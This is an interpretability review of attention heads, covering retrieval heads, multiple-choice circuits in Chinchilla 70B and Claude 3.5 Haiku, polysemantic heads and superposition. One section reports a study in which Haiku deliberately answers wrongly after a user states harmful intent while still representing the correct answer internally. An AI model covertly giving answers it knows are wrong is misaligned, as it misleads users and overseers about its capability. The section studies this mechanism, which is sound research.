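*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* reports a higher share of retrieval heads in models with wider heads. Its models share their training data and differ only in how their full-attention layers divide a fixed budget into heads, which is the kind of controlled comparison missing for GQA. The researchers looked for retrieval heads only in the full-attention layers, because three of every four attention layers are sliding-window layers, whose heads reach back only 512 tokens.

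In the models with 0.6 billion parameters, the average counts after training on long texts equal about 7% of those heads when each head is 128 numbers wide, 17% at 256 and 26% at 512. The researchers found the same pattern in models with 3 billion parameters.

Wider heads also retrieved better. This is the average score on RULER, the set of retrieval tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to about 260,000 tokens:

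| Width of each head | 0.6B, average of three runs | 3B, one run |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

Scores varied between runs of the smaller models, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points, and each of the larger models had only one run. The trend is therefore less certain than it looks in the table, although the widest heads did best at both sizes.

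The researchers also widened only the queries and keys, or only the values. Widening only the queries and keys scored 37.8. Widening only the values scored 31.3, no better than keeping all three narrow. The QK circuit therefore seems to limit retrieval more than the values do.

Most of the extra improvement from training on long texts came from changes outside the heads' weights. When the researchers froze all the attention matrices during that training, the narrowest heads gained nothing and the widest gained 7.4 points. Unfreezing the matrices added about 2 points at every width. The rest of the model apparently learned to give wide heads better input, which is broadly similar to what the address block does for attention in a hybrid.

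### Which findings carry over

Retrieval still depends on a few heads in models with GQA and in hybrids that replace most attention layers. The evidence comes from ablations at 7 billion parameters and from the small models that kept only their selected heads. For MLA, the evidence covers only one small model, which was not ablated or tested for retrieval heads.

Head counts from the early studies are not directly comparable with counts in newer designs. A GQA model has different numbers of query heads and key-value heads, and a wide head is not equivalent to a narrow one. The original retrieval score is undefined for linear-attention heads because it depends on which token receives the most softmax attention. Researchers can instead use each token's contribution to the output, as Bick and colleagues did for their maps, but the old threshold of 0.1 has no established meaning on that scale.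 Causal tests are easier to transfer because researchers can ablate or patch a block of linear attention without deciding what counts as a head.

In a hybrid model, a list of retrieval heads also omits the layers that determine what those heads attend to. This is partly true of ordinary transformers too, where S-inhibition heads affect where the name-mover heads attend. But the components missing from the list there are other heads and MLPs, which the same survey could examine.

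With learned sparse attention, the retrieval score can still be computed, but a score of zero is ambiguous because the selector may never have passed the needle to the head. Researchers would need to record which tokens the selector chose at each step and score a head only on the steps where those tokens included the needle.

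## Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each traced how one of their own closed models answers multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla 70B, a research model from 2022, and Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their results can be compared.

### A task that only the largest Chinchilla model could do

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods developed on tiny models also work on Chinchilla 70B, which has 5,120 attention heads in 80 layers. Each prompt contained an MMLU question with four options, (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

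To answer, a model has to work out which option is right and then find the letter that belongs to it. The researchers measured how often three Chinchilla models favoured the right letter, and how often they favoured the text of the right answer, after five worked examples:

| Model | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

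Random guessing scores 25%. The 7B model had some relevant knowledge, since it beat guessing when scored on the text of the answers, but it could not use that knowledge to choose the right letter. A second test required no knowledge. It asked, for example, which option corresponds to "concent", and one of the options was "concent". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models divided their probability about evenly among the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

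The smaller models therefore had no working mechanism for this task, so studying Chinchilla 7B could not have revealed how Chinchilla 70B picks an answer letter. The same limit applies to any ability that appears only in frontier models.

Size is only part of the reason. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. Results from newer models support this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that Qwen2.5 1.5B, Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B all scored more than 20 points above chance on three sets of questions. On one set, which needed no knowledge ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), Olmo 7B went from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, with no change in its size.

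Even a model that fails the task may have part of the mechanism. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" heads, whose queries and keys can reveal the right option even when the model struggles to give that option's letter. Lieberum and colleagues traced the circuit only in the 70B model, so it is unknown whether Chinchilla 7B had such heads.

### Forty-five components that write the answer

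Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate what each component adds directly to the logit of each letter. For a component with output f, the direct contribution to letter X and the net contribution are

$$d_X = \frac{(W_U f)_X}{\mathrm{RMS}}, \qquad \text{net}_X = d_X - \frac{d_A + d_B + d_C + d_D}{4}$$

where W_U converts a vector into logits and RMS is the factor by which the model rescales the final residual stream. Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the logit of B and 0.1 to each of the others. The average is 0.3, so its net contribution to B is 0.6. A head that adds 0.5 to all four letters has a net contribution of zero, since it helps the model to answer with a letter but not to choose the right one.

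Lieberum and colleagues averaged each component's net contribution to the correct letter over 128 prompts from six topics that Chinchilla 70B handles well. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) made up 80% of the total positive contribution. The 32 heads are about 0.6% of the model's heads.

That 80% covers only direct contributions and leaves out components that act through others, as well as those that lower the right letter's logit. The researchers therefore checked the set by activation patching. They ran the model on one question and replaced the activity of all 45 components with their activity on a second question that had a different right letter. The model then gave the second question's letter with most of its usual accuracy.

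The results were more confusing when the components were patched one at a time. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller total effect, and nearly all the components seemed to work against the right answer when it was B. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for either result, though they suspect that other components compensate when only one changes. The joint patch is better evidence, but it shows only that information about the answer passes through these 45 components near the end, not how the model chose the option.

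### Correct-letter heads and content gatherers

The researchers sorted the heads by where they attend from the last token of the prompt, giving more weight to tokens with large value vectors. They describe four groups, with blurred boundaries:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one particular letter, whichever option is right.
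- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLPs were specialised too. They strongly promoted one or two letters when those were right, but helped little or even did some harm when another letter was right. So Chinchilla's general ability to answer these questions comes partly from components that work for only some letters. The correct-letter heads can in principle handle any of the four, and one of them, in layer 40, makes the largest direct contribution of any component.

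Correct-letter heads depend on earlier heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers. These attend from the last token of the prompt to the end of the right option's text. Their output changes the queries of the correct-letter heads, which then attend to the right letter and copy it. MLPs at each letter's position strengthen the information about which letter it is, equally for right and wrong options.

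One content gatherer, in layer 24, adds little to the output directly but had by far the largest effect when the researchers patched single components. They did not find out how content gatherers pick out the right option, and they present the whole circuit as a hypothesis.

### Four letters in three dimensions

Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know what a correct-letter head matches when it attends to "B". They collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average and the deviation from that average:

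$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + q'\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k' + q'\cdot k'$$

Only the last term showed which answer was right. If the key at the right letter had carried a general mark for "correct", the average query could have picked it out, and the third term would also have been informative. The third term was not informative, so the choice has to come from the query, which changes with the right answer.

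Three directions captured 65–80% of the variation in these deviations. When the researchers kept only those three directions in each correct-letter head, the heads selected the letter just as well. The keys formed four clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. When B was the right answer, the query pointed towards the B cluster.

Four letters never need more than three dimensions, even in a head that works with vectors of 128 numbers. Once the average is subtracted, the centres of the four key clusters add up to zero, so they lie in a space of at most three dimensions, whatever distinguishes the letters. The experiment does show that the heads can do without the rest of the variation, but not whether the three directions represent the letters themselves or their positions in the list.

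The researchers guessed that the directions stood for "Nth item in a list". If so, they should work equally well with other labels. But with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, whereas changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without intervention, and the correct-letter heads hardly attended to the numbers.

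The keys for the second item pointed in a similar direction whatever its label, but they were shorter for unusual labels. Shorter keys and queries weaken attention to the right letter by lowering its score. If the other three letters have a score of 0, lowering the right letter's score from 4 to 2 reduces its share of the attention from about 95% to 71%.

An item's position in a list is therefore only part of what these heads match. They may also depend on the particular letters A to D, or Chinchilla's training data may have included too few lists with other labels for the model to represent them as strongly. A simple program with a variable for item number would describe the heads roughly but could not predict what they do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

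Small open models also differ in how they handle labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the answer choices are labeled A to D, a single head in layer 24 of Olmo 7B carries most of the information about the choice. When the labels are letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gives some probability to A, B, C and D, although they are not in the prompt. It switches to the right label only in layer 29. Qwen2.5 1.5B makes a similar late switch.

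*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) tested two other models with shuffled labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, the representations of the labels still mostly followed their order in the list. In Qwen3-8B, the representations changed a lot, so they seem to mix position with alphabetical order, as they may in Chinchilla.

### The "correct answer" feature in Haiku

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. Haiku answered "B".

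QK attribution partly explained why the model read from B rather than A or C. In a fairly small group of heads, the query at the end of the prompt matched "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when other features indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

To test this, the researchers turned down the "correct answer" features on option B, only in the keys. In two further versions, they also added these features to option A or option C. These interventions changed Haiku's answer, which is good evidence that the heads use the features to select an option. They don't show exactly where the heads read the features, because the researchers intervened at every token from the start of an option's text to the start of the next option's text. For option B, that includes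 the line break and the letter "C".

How Haiku judges that 1945 is correct is mostly unknown. The "correct answer" features appear to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question. Tracing them further back leads to activity that the sparse autoencoder did not capture.

### Chinchilla and Haiku compared

Both models find the right option and then its letter, but the details may differ:

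| Step | Chinchilla 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the options | Unknown | "Correct answer" features appear on the right option; their origin is only partly known |
| Reading from the right option | Content gatherers attend to the end of its text | Answer-selection heads attend to its tokens because of the "correct answer" features |
| Finding the letter | Correct-letter heads attend to the letter, guided by what the content gatherers wrote | Hypothesis: the option's tokens already hold a copy of the letter, which answer-selection heads pass on, and later heads then attend to the letter itself |
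| Raising the letter's logit | Correct-letter heads, with other heads and MLPs | Features for "B" and for saying "B" |

Haiku's answer-selection heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct-letter heads, because they attend to the option rather than to the letter in front of it. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the key at the letter "B" can contain information about option A, but not about whether B is right. A correct-letter head therefore needs a query that already specifies the answer, while an answer-selection head can use the same query for every question because features on the options distinguish them.

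Lieberum and colleagues had considered a mechanism much like the one proposed for Haiku, in which the model copies each letter onto its option's text and reads it from there, as in induction. They ruled it out for the heads that write Chinchilla's answer, because those heads attend to the letters. Chinchilla could still use it at an earlier stage, since they did not work out what the content gatherers copy, and it may include the letter.

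The evidence is also broader for Chinchilla than for Haiku. The Chinchilla results are averages over many questions, and the researchers found largely the same components on a made-up set of questions that need no knowledge. The Haiku steering experiment used one question with three options, and it did not separately test the hypothesis that the letter is copied onto the option's text.

### Whether options can carry a mark for "correct"

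*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection to the account of Haiku, arguing that for some questions the model cannot mark an option as correct while reading it. If the options come before the question, the model reads them without having seen the question. Even with the question first, a model asked which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors cannot determine whether "rock" wins until it has read the other hand.

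Some models can still answer when the question comes last. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct correctly answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The post ranks heads by their direct contribution to the right letter, as in the Chinchilla study, and finds nearly the same heads for both orders. The pattern was the same in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models on simpler questions. The post concludes that a "correct answer" feature is not the main mechanism for either order.

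The argument about options-first prompts is sound, but the comparison of heads is weaker evidence. In Chinchilla, the heads that write the letter depend on earlier heads for the choice. Two different ways of choosing could therefore use the same final heads, and the post acknowledges that its method might miss such a difference. Haiku may mark correct options when the question comes first and do something else when the question comes last.

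Wong and colleagues give better evidence for such a mark in open models. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, they found a single direction in the residual stream at the line break after each option that indicates whether the model will choose that option. They found it with a classifier trained on science questions, and in the middle and later layers the same direction also perfectly separated right from wrong options on simple colour questions.

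They then took two prompts with different right letters and copied only the value along this direction from options in the first prompt to the options with the same letter in the second. This gave a wrong option in the second prompt the value of a right one, and the right option the value of a wrong one. The change moved the logit of the first prompt's right letter 75–87% of the way to its value in the first prompt in Llama, and 38–45% of the way in Qwen. The intervention is similar to the steering in Haiku, and its effect was similar in Llama but weaker in Qwen.

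Wong and colleagues also found that the position of the chosen option is readable soon after the last option, while its letter becomes readable only near the end of the prompt. This fits the order of steps in both larger models. An open model with 3 billion parameters therefore has at least a partial counterpart to a mechanism that could not have been found in any Chinchilla model below 70 billion. Researchers could use small open models to test the steps that remain hypothetical in Haiku.

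### When Haiku gives a wrong answer on purpose

A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined what happens to answer-selection heads when Haiku withholds a correct answer. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement that the user intended harm came before the questions.

Haiku still seemed to represent the right answer. For about 93% of the questions, the "correct answer" feature was stronger on the right option than on the wrong one. But the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong option. If a later component had reversed the choice, these heads would still have attended mostly to the right option, so the interference happened in or before them.

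Anthropic traced it to a feature that is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the heads' queries, this feature interacts negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys, which lowers the heads' attention to the correct option. In one head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer" features, so being correct still raises the heads' attention to an option.

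Turning down the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when researchers did so only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Interventions on the harm features worked less well. Turning them down on the right option did not reliably restore the right answer, but turning them up on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that many features across many layers may represent harm, and notes that the decomposition into features misses some of what interacts with the refusal feature.

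The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. Anthropic does not yet know whether later training created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. Either way, finding the answer-selection heads with neutral questions would not have shown what they do after a threat. An accurate description of a head in a base model may miss behaviour that matters in the commercial version.

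### The answer-selection head on ordinary text

The researchers had chosen these heads for their role in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues later examined one of them on a broad sample of text, and none of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. This is not very surprising, since such questions make up a small part of the text and a model is unlikely to use a whole head only for them.

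The head also responded when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text, and in a dialogue between two speakers. In every example the researchers examined, its OV circuit copied content from the token it attended to. The features in the QK circuit varied with the kind of text but followed a common pattern. A feature in the key marked content as relevant, and a feature in the query indicated that the model was about to produce content marked that way. For multiple-choice questions, the key feature was "correct answer" and the query feature was "about to answer a multiple-choice question".

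The head seems to treat different marks of relevant content as versions of one thing, rather than doing several separate jobs that happen to look alike. When the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, they found that it ended up near other features for relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. The researchers found the same pattern in the queries.

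If that is right, a model could learn to answer multiple-choice questions by marking the correct option and using a head that already copies marked content, rather than developing a new head. This might help explain how Olmo 7B learned the format so quickly. Chinchilla 7B may have had a suitable head but lacked the features needed to use it for this task. Nobody has tested either possibility.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, broad function, but they looked closely at only a handful of examples and say they are nowhere near a complete account. Their description is also too imprecise to test, because "copies relevant content" fits many kinds of text and it is hard to say in advance which example would contradict it. For now, anyone who wants to find the corresponding head in another model would have to start again from multiple-choice questions.

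## What a head does outside the task that gave it its name

The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku got its name from multiple-choice questions, but it is also active on text that contains none. The same could be true of most named heads, because researchers usually write prompts for one task, find the heads that matter on those prompts, and name them after the task. They test for induction heads with repeated random tokens and for retrieval heads with a hidden sentence, but most of what a language model reads and writes resembles neither test.

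If a head also does other things on ordinary text, its name describes only part of what it does, even in the model where researchers found it. Heads in two models could then share a name but have little else in common. Conversely, if several heads share one job, two models could do that job in the same way even though no head in one matches a head in the other.

### A head that measures lines and links the parts of years

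To predict a line break in text with lines of similar width, a model has to track how long each line is. Researchers had already found a head in an early layer of Haiku that helps with this. It attends from one line break to the previous one and computes the line's width, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before.

Luger and colleagues then examined this line-width head on a broad sample of text and found two more jobs. It links the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also links the parts of years. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The three jobs account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

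A head can represent different tokens in similar ways, so the researchers also checked its queries, keys and outputs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the line breaks, words and years formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues treat this method as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation need not be those that affect attention. But together with the attention patterns, it made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

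Knowing all three jobs was not enough to predict how the head treats a given year. In individual examples, QK attribution matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit, so a prediction based on them would have been wrong for 1987 to 1999.

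Ablating this head to study line breaks would probably also affect split words and dates. The researchers might have called it a year head if they had studied dates first.

### A head that attends to the item that does not belong

Luger and colleagues only partly understand another head, in Haiku's middle layers. The tokens with the most attention were mostly places, with some people and sports teams, but the connections between them made little sense at first. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

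The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a named country when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If its attention didn't depend on which country each city was in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The explanation is in the head's QK circuit. The researchers subtracted the averages from the queries for countries and the keys for cities, then measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

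The head therefore seems to suppress the cities that belong, and the softmax shifts their share of the attention to the one that doesn't. In an invented example, the four cities in the country each have a score of −2 and the foreign city has a score of 0. If these were the only tokens, the foreign city would get about 65% of the attention, even though its own score doesn't mark it as foreign.

This pattern was much less clear on natural text. Some of the passages that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and others contained only places from the same region. In one passage, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a laugh. The passage had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written features for Zambia onto "a", so the later head was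 linking Ivory Coast to Zambia, a connection that isn't visible from the words alone.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the account predicts. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, still far below the value for Ivory Coast, so something else about Ivory Coast must also matter. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. Their account covers where the head attends, but what it then contributes to Haiku's output is still unknown.

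### Most heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs

Researchers had long suspected that heads like the line-width head are common. In 2024, one group examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each attention layer and listed the ten features each head contributed to most. All ten features were related in only 14 heads. The group concluded that more than 90% of the heads have at least two jobs.

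One head in layer 10 had features that involved both copying numbers and completing web addresses. Ablating this head hurt the model on both tasks much more than ablating other heads in the same layer, which confirmed that it contributes to both.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one head promoted words that fit the topic of the text. The researchers counted this as several jobs because the topics were unrelated, but noted that it could be one job, keeping to the topic. The same ambiguity applies to the answer-selection head in Haiku. Ten features are also too few to establish that a head has only one job, so some of the 14 heads may have others.

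The same survey found that two heads with the same name can behave differently. Two heads in layer 5 both continue repeated sequences, but one does so mostly when at least two tokens in a row match. When the researchers edited natural examples so that only one token matched, this head's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still scored about 0.45. Both would pass the usual test, because it uses a long random sequence repeated exactly, which has many matching tokens in a row.

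### One job shared by several heads

In attention superposition, several heads jointly perform one function, and each also contributes to others. Suppose that after "Harry", one head adds 1 to the logits of both "Potter" and "Styles", while a second head adds 1 to "Potter" and subtracts 1 from "Styles". Together they raise "Potter" by 2 and leave "Styles" unchanged. Someone who studied only one of these heads would miss this combined effect, and would conclude that the first head promotes the surnames of famous Harrys or that the second suppresses "Styles".

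A head can perform several functions without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that its output is a many-dimensional vector, so it can write the width of a line in one direction and information about a year in another, and later layers can read the two separately. A single MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need the activations of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is in superposition.

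In May 2023, Anthropic described attention superposition in one-layer toy models trained on sequences in which certain pairs of tokens predicted a third. When there were more conflicting patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading. It later acknowledged that two heads are enough to solve this task, one that copies and one that does the reverse, so the toy models were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

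*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports preliminary signs of superposition in another small transformer. On average, each head in its second layer put about 80% of its attention on the correct token. But on a given sequence the heads' attention patterns could be quite different, and their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

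### Anthropic's evidence from an 18-layer model

Toy models may not resemble real ones in this respect. In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues published evidence from an 18-layer language model in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, called a multi-token transcoder, with 100,000 features. Each feature f picks up information at one token and moves it to later tokens, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

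$$A_f = \sum_h w_{f,h}\,A_h$$

where A_h is the attention pattern of head h and w_{f,h} is a learned weight. They then trained a second version in which every feature had to use a single head. To imitate the layer equally well, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

The single-head version was likely to do worse even without superposition, because the flexible version can match it by setting all but one weight to zero, and the restriction may also make training harder. The evidence for superposition is therefore the size of the gap, which Jermyn and colleagues describe as a moderate reason to believe in it. Induction seemed less spread out across heads, since its features relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

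The researchers also looked for functions shared between layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, separately and together. At the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence of representations that span layers. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so their values may contain much of the same information. Separate autoencoders would then represent the same features twice, and a joint one would need about half as many even if the heads in the two layers worked independently.

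Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague presents at a lab meeting, but they were more confident than before that models have superposition across both heads and layers. About a year later, Luger and colleagues, an overlapping group, suspected the same but had no confirmed example in a real language model. These statements are compatible because comparing two replacement layers can suggest that heads share jobs without identifying a specific shared job. Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together.

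### Units smaller than a head

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried to replace heads with better units. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they trained substitutes for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each Llama layer has 32 heads, and its substitute has about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at any token. Each unit can write in only one direction.

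Some of these units are very specific. When Llama reads "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

About 25% of the units corresponded to more than one of the original heads. In Pythia, for example, a unit that predicts a repeated "you" was split almost equally between two heads in layer 5. Both heads are recognisable induction heads on their own, so this is not the example Luger and colleagues are looking for. The 25% also depends on the method. Luger and colleagues point out that units with one output direction break up broad jobs such as copying, which may be better understood as one job. If a model has two general induction heads, a search for a separate "you" unit will probably find it in both.

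*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components that usually span several heads. It finds that attending to the previous token, one of the simplest jobs researchers have named a head after, is spread across heads in this way. The model studied has only 67 million parameters, according to Goodfire's description of the method, and it is unclear whether large models divide this job in the same way.

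A head's role may also depend on its interactions with other heads. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports this for several Llama 3 models tested on grammar, common sense and mathematics. It also found that a model can contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for the same task, so two searches of the same model could correctly identify different heads.

### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

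Researchers usually support a claim about a head's function with some combination of three tests: ablating the head, training a probe to read information about the task from its activity, and restoring its normal activity after an ablation to see whether performance recovers. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a fourth test of whether the head's activity can transfer the computation to another prompt.

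For example, the question "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" requires addition, and "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" requires subtraction. If a head represents "add", copying its activity from the first prompt into the second should move the model's answer from 2:00 towards 8:00.

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, comparisons, dates, times and properties of digits, with factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, ablating five selected heads hurt performance on the target questions clearly more than on any other type.

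A higher score for 8:00 alone would not show that addition had been transferred, so Quirke added controls. In one, both prompts require the same computation, so there is no new operation to transfer. In another, the prompts require different computations but have the same answer. A third puts a prompt's own activity back into it, which should change nothing.

Ablating Qwen's most important head for time questions together with four others lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.9 nats on those questions and by at most 0.5 on other kinds. Restoring only that head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21 nats, which would look like a successful transfer without controls. The increase was 1.34 nats when both prompts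 asked for the same operation, and impossible answers also became more likely, so the head was carrying something general about the source prompt.

None of the other heads in the following table passed the test either. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the answer to the prompt that supplied the activity:

| Model and questions | Layer of the head (counting from 0) | Ablation damage repaired | Change in the other prompt's answer (nats) |
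|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0 | 82% | +1.21 (control: +1.34) |
| Llama, digits | 0 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8 | 95% | +0.13 (the control moved about as much) |

Only about 8 of the 15 combinations, excluding the factual questions, received the full test with controls. Each kind of question had only 25 examples, and the statistical analysis of the head transfers is incomplete.

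The method also may not have been able to detect a successful transfer. As a check, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen's activations. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained for the purpose, the method overrode the prompt in only one of three training runs. In the other two, the model had not formed a compact representation of the operation that could be moved. Quirke therefore concludes that the four kinds of evidence are separate, not that these models lack a transferable representation of the operation.

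Attention superposition may explain the failures. In the subtraction prompt, all the other heads can still attend to the word "before", and if they jointly represent the operation, changing one head or even five may not be enough. Transfers of larger units worked in other models, with 45 components transferred together in Chinchilla 70B and a whole block of linear attention in Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Quirke's test would be worth repeating with larger groups of heads.

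The three usual tests also differ in how much evidence they provide about a particular head. Probes on random heads from the same layers identified the kind of question at least as well as probes on the selected heads, so a successful probe is almost no evidence that a head is special.

### What a partial description is good for

An incomplete description of a head can still be useful. The account of the odd-one-out head correctly predicted that replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" would nearly eliminate the attention to "a". Turning down the "correct answer" features in Haiku changed its answer, although nobody can fully describe the heads that read them. Developers can also save memory by giving only retrieval heads access to a whole document. What else those heads do hardly matters here, because developers can measure accuracy directly on the tasks they care about.

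It is riskier to use a partial description to predict what a model will do in a new situation. Nothing in the description of the line-width head indicated that it would fail after 1986.

A head's name can be wrong even on simple tests. A head in layer 23 of Qwen seemed specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probabilities. But when he counted the correct answers that became wrong after ablation, he found 9% for arithmetic and 10% for another kind of question, mostly about times. He describes the head as one that supports the answer while the model is writing it, not as an arithmetic head.

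Luger and colleagues needed only one prompt template to try every year, and doing so corrected a rule that had looked complete. For a claim about a head to be useful elsewhere, researchers should therefore state which inputs they tried.

### When heads don't match but algorithms might

Suppose two models both link line breaks, split words and years. In the first, one head handles line breaks and years, and another handles split words. In the second, one head handles line breaks and split words, and another handles years. Ablating the line-break head would also impair the handling of years in the first model and of split words in the second. Comparing the models head by head would therefore show a difference, even if each of the three computations were identical in both.

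This could explain some of the differences between models in earlier experiments. Anand and colleagues compared three models and found almost no agreement on which task's retrieval heads did the most damage when ablated. When comparing two numbers, Gemma 2 9B had no head that stood out, while the Qwen models had one or two. If several heads in Gemma do what one head does in Qwen, patching them one at a time would give this result. But that wouldn't explain why the two kinds of answer became distinguishable so much earlier in Gemma, relative to the layer with its top head. This difference in timing may reflect a real difference in the algorithm.

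A failure to match heads is therefore only weak evidence that two models use different algorithms. A match is also less informative, because two heads that pass the same induction test may need different numbers of matching tokens, as in GPT-2 small, or have different additional jobs.

Researchers can compare models without matching heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) adds up the attention that each token in a document receives from all the heads, and compares the resulting profiles across 67 models and 850 documents. The correlation between two models is high if the tokens rank similarly by attention received, however that attention is distributed among the heads. But the profile leaves out which tokens the attention came from and what the heads copied, so models with different algorithms could have similar profiles.

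Moving a component from one model to another is a stricter test. Researchers moved the block of linear attention from Qwen to Granite, and it still worked, without requiring heads in the two models to correspond. Nobody appears to have tried such a move for the tasks that induction heads and retrieval heads are named after.
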